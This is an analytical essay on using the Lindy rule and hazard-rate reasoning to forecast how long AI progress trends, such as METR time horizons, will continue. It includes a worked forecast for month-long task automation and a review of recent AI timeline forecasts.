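*The Lindy Effect* (Toby Ord, 2023) describes an argument for the rule by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. If the trend, now seven years old, ends within two years, today falls in the last two-ninths of its life. If today is not a special moment, the chance of this is two-ninths, or 22%. Gott tested the approach on the 44 Broadway plays running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 of them had closed, all within his 95% ranges.

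But those ranges are enormous. For a seven-year-old trend, the 95% range for the time remaining runs from nine weeks to 273 years. Ord also points out that a method's estimates can be too high as often as they are too low and still be bad. If we predicted every year that each person would live as long again as they had lived so far, our errors would balance over whole lifetimes, but we would give a five-year-old five more years and an eighty-year-old another eighty. A table of life expectancies would give much better predictions, and the Lindy rule is meant for forecasters who have nothing comparable.

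### Why a trend's age is evidence

A trend's age matters when the forecaster doesn't know its hazard rate. If the forecaster knows that the rate is a constant 10% a year, a fifty-year-old trend is as likely to end next year as a new one.

Suppose a trend's hazard rate, the rate at which such trends end, is either 5% or 50% a year, and both seem equally likely at first. About 70% of the low-risk trends last seven years, but only 3% of the high-risk ones do. A trend that has lasted seven years is therefore 96% likely to be low-risk, and its expected hazard rate has fallen from 27.5% to about 7% a year. The expected rate falls because the forecaster has learned which kind of trend it probably is, not because the trend has become sturdier.

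Ord does the same calculation with every rate between zero and some maximum, K, equally likely. The chance that a trend lasts t years is then

(1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt).

When Kt is large, this is very nearly 1/(Kt). Dividing the chance of lasting t + s years by the chance of lasting t years cancels K and gives t/(t + s), which is the Lindy rule. When Kt is small, the rule is inaccurate. A forecaster who was sure that the hazard rate was at most 20% a year would put the chance of an end within Alexander's two years at 14% instead of 22%.

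Other assumptions raise the formula to a power, a:

(t / (t + s))^a.

| Assumption | a | Chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| The trend's strength drifts at random until it hits a floor | 0.5 | 12% |
| The median time remaining equals the age | 1 | 22% |
| The average time remaining equals the age | 2 | 40% |

People often state the rule as an average, as Alexander does at first, but his 22% comes from the median version. Ord shows that the two versions are incompatible. He also finds that a equals 2 if the hazard rate rises in proportion to the trend's age, so even a trend that gradually becomes more likely to end can follow a version of the rule.

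The rule fails when the hazard rate rises exponentially, as it does for people in later life. A trend nearing a known ceiling may have this kind of hazard rate, and if it does, its long history is no reason to expect it to continue. The rule also overstates how long very old trends will last if the hazard rate cannot fall below some minimum.

We can check the rule against the record of real technologies. For a 15-year-old trend, the rule gives a 40% chance of ending within ten years. Farmer and Lafond's cost data imply an 18% chance of a stall for a typical technology with 15 yearly changes on record, and an equal chance of a speed-up of the same size, for a total of 36%. The close agreement is partly luck, since the definitions differ. But a trend can also end by speeding up, so 40% is too high an estimate for the chance of a slowdown alone.

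### When did the trend begin?

The most serious objection to the rule is that its result depends on a start date the forecaster chooses. Alexander calls his own choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary and mentions 2017 as an alternative. The table shows how his 22% changes with other start dates.

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt's perceptron, 1957 | 69 years | 3% |
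| First GPT model (2017 by Alexander's dating) | 9 years | 18% |
| Start of the "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in time horizons, 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Anthropic's acceleration, October 2025 | 1 year | 67% |

The growth rate of METR's time horizons has changed gradually, so more data doesn't settle whether one trend has been speeding up since 2019 or a new one began in 2024. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024 on its old tasks and 89 days on its new ones.

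A forecaster can make the choice of a trend's start date much less arbitrary by asking what growth rate the forecast depends on. If horizons only need to keep doubling every seven months or faster, the trend dates from 2019. If they need to double every four months, a return to seven-month doublings would make the forecast fail, and the relevant trend began around 2024. People who combine the fast rate of the last two years with the survival record of the last seven are claiming more confidence than either trend supports.

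### Questions to ask of a claimed limit

Someone who knows what drives a trend can forecast it better than the Lindy rule can. Alexander thinks anyone who claims AI will stop short of some level should either present a model of its progress, with figures for factors such as data centre growth, or explain why they reject the rule's default.

A claimed limit matters only if it bounds the quantity that the advance needs. Heat capped clock speeds but did not affect forecasts of transistor counts. Averages can hide the relevant quantity. In OpenAI's November figures, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. A limit on either kind of work could delay a fully automated researcher, even if the average success rate kept rising.

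If the limit does bound the right quantity, the forecaster should ask how many doublings beyond the required level it lies. A limit ten doublings beyond that level makes no difference, but a limit only half a doubling beyond it will probably cause a delay.

A forecast should distinguish a limit on one design from a limit on all designs. Propellers had a speed limit that jet engines did not. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) gives an example from AI in which two systems used the same model and got different results. In one study, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for six days on open research problems, and experts rejected both of its papers. Google's ScientistTwo used the same model for its coding and experiments, and human reviewers rated its papers about as highly as accepted conference papers. The comparison is loose, because ScientistTwo's tasks came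 with programs to score the results and its builders ran the evaluation. Still, the first study could not show what the model would do in a different system.

Gusev and Bernal Neira conclude that a failure is evidence only about the model tested, on that date. On a set of 70 scientific tasks, for example, Opus 4.8 scored 10%, GPT-5.6 Sol 22%, Claude Fable 5.1 53% and GPT-6 Astra 65%, though the last two scores come from the models' developers. This is good advice about particular failures, but it can't rule out a limit. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results for several of the older tests they cite, and researchers may be keener to repeat a test when they expect a better score.

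A forecaster also has to ask who would pay for a substitute, because even one that physics allows won't arrive if it has no customers. Chip makers could earn back the price of better lithography machines, whereas few passengers would have paid extra to fly faster.

Then there is the time that a substitute takes, which has varied enormously.

| Obstacle | What got past it | Approximate wait |
|---|---|---|
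| Weaker returns from pre-training, late 2024 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | None |
| Heat in single-core processors, 2004 | Two cores on a chip | 1 year |
| No good way to train layered networks, 1969 | Backpropagation | 17 years |
| Concorde's fuel costs, 1976 | Nothing yet | 50 years so far |

In the two quick cases, engineers were already working on the substitute when the old approach ran into trouble. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model two months before the slowdown reports, and Intel had already planned dual-core chips. So asking whether a substitute exists in a laboratory today is more useful than asking whether people are generally good at finding substitutes.

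A delay also sets a fast trend back further than a slow one. Two years is one doubling for a chip maker following Moore's law, but six doublings for a measure that doubles every four months.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI model will complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or 167 hours. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in the spring of 2026. From 16 hours to 167 is

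log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings,

which takes about 13.5 months at four months per doubling. Counting from the start of April 2026, the date is the middle of May 2027. The probabilities below are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with them can put in others.

The forecaster begins with the Lindy rule. If the trend was 84 months old in April 2026, because it began in 2019, the chance that it lasts another 13.5 months is

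84 / (84 + 13.5) = 86%.

If it was 24 months old, because it began in 2024, the chance is 24/37.5, or 64%.

The trend could speed up or slow down. Suppose that, if it changes, there is a 50% chance it speeds up and brings the date forward, a 25% chance the doubling time goes back to seven months, and a 25% chance progress stalls for years.

Next comes a limit that the forecaster knows something about. Suppose a shortage of chips or money threatens to slow progress from January 2027. For that to delay the advance, three things have to be true:

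- The growth of computing power slows sharply at about that time. Say 40%.
- Horizons depend on computing power so closely that their doubling time returns to seven months. Say 80%, given the slowdown in computing power.
- Nobody makes up the difference in time with better algorithms or anything else. Say 60%, given all of the above.

Multiplying these gives 19%, or roughly 20%. The last 4.5 months of the original schedule would then take 7.9 months, so the advance would arrive in late August 2027 instead of May.

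The table combines the two kinds of risk. It ignores the possibility that the pace changes twice.

| Month-long tasks by | Trend dated from 2019 | Trend dated from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2027 | 76% | 69% |
| End of August 2027 | 94% | 84% |
| End of 2027 | 96% | 88% |
| End of March 2028 | 97% | 91% |
| Later, or never | 3% | 9% |

For example, the 69% is the sum of a 51% chance that the pace doesn't change (0.64 × 0.8) and an 18% chance that it speeds up (half of 0.36).

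The median date is May 2027 in both columns, and it would change only if the forecaster thought the shortage of chips or money was more than 50% likely to cause a delay. The possible limits mainly affect the risk of a long wait, which is almost three times as high if the trend dates from 2024. Someone who only needs a best guess can almost ignore the limits here, but they matter to someone who would lose a lot of money if the advance came three years late.

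The forecaster can also update as time passes. If the four-month pace held until the end of November 2026, the younger trend is then 32 months old and has to continue for only 5.5 more. The chance of arrival by mid-May rises to 76%, compared with 78% for the older trend, so the choice of starting date now makes little difference. METR's November results don't quite establish that the pace held, since they show continued exponential growth only for some abilities.

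This method counts some of the risk twice. The Lindy rule already covers every cause of a break, including shortages of chips and money, but the forecaster then adds the risk of those shortages separately. A forecaster who has examined the main limits carefully should reduce the unexplained risk to compensate, though there is no exact way to decide by how much.

### Errors that matter more than the limit

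Errors in the other inputs can move the date further than the possible limits do. If each doubling takes seven months throughout, the forecast reaches month-long tasks in late March 2028, ten months later. ErnestScribbler found that METR's horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by nearly five months each way.

The choice of measure makes the largest difference to the forecast. Naam gives METR's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A one-month horizon at the same success rate is 5.4 doublings away, so with a doubling every four months it would arrive in January 2028. But Naam estimates that on real research tasks the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Sixteen minutes is 9.3 doublings short of a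 month. Even if that horizon doubled every four months, which is much faster than it has been growing, it would not reach a month until November 2029.

METR had expected some gap, because experts can often finish a task much faster than the generally skilled people it timed, perhaps ten times faster. Naam finds a more than thirtyfold gap. A forecaster who needs AI to do real research reliably should therefore worry about the starting point before the ceiling.

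### How current forecasters treat limits

The AI Futures Project, the group behind a 2025 scenario called AI 2027, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts of AI progress. Until the summer of 2026, its main milestone was the "automated coder", an AI so good that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

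In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a forecast in August based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers worked twice as fast with AI, that the excess over normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If programmers were only 4% faster with AI, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible figure, the same calculation would give 2030.

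That simple calculation includes no ceiling, and the forecasters allow for limits afterwards, mostly by judgement. Lifland moves his dates later because the model may contain mistakes and because data could run short. Brendan Halstead lowered the full model's probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly to allow for obstacles nobody has thought of. Since August, the AI Futures Project has also made all its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude any delay from laws or deliberate pauses. Readers who expect such delays have to add them.

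The forecasts changed abruptly in November, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the company's research. They saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but said they were not confident in this judgement and had changed their minds several times.

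Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They meant a system that a company would gain more from than from a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods gave arrival dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

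The size of this revision casts doubt on the forecasts' precision. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance to an acceleration as large as the one the group inferred from METR's findings. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model's range of likely outcomes was far too narrow, and the group is now looking for faults in the model.

Outsiders can't easily judge which, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) says the report "is missing too much". The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.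 METR, which saw the redacted data, is sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

Other forecasters put more weight on obstacles. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less than 50% likely, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows down. Toby Ord derived the Lindy rule by assuming an unknown hazard rate, but he relies on specific evidence about AI. He expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027 because of the cost of reinforcement learning. In the survey that Bengio and colleagues reported early in 2026, the median superforecaster gave only an 8% chance that AI would make six years of progress in two, though that was long before METR's report.

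Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that large language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence. His claim is about one design, and he works on another. Even if he is right, the delay depends on how long the alternative takes to develop.

Few of these forecasts have been graded yet. The AI Futures Project grades AI 2027 by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. It estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace in April and at 70% to 90% in August, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The group is grading its own work, and it left out some older predictions in August, but it reports misses. The speed-up from AI was well behind the scenario, and China had not merged its AI projects, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026.

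Sceptics have so far had a poor record of predicting plateaus. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that critics were already describing diminishing returns from deep learning in 2022, and that progress has continued past every plateau predicted since, though they accept that a plateau could still come. Many such predictions, including LeCun's, have no date, which makes them hard to score.
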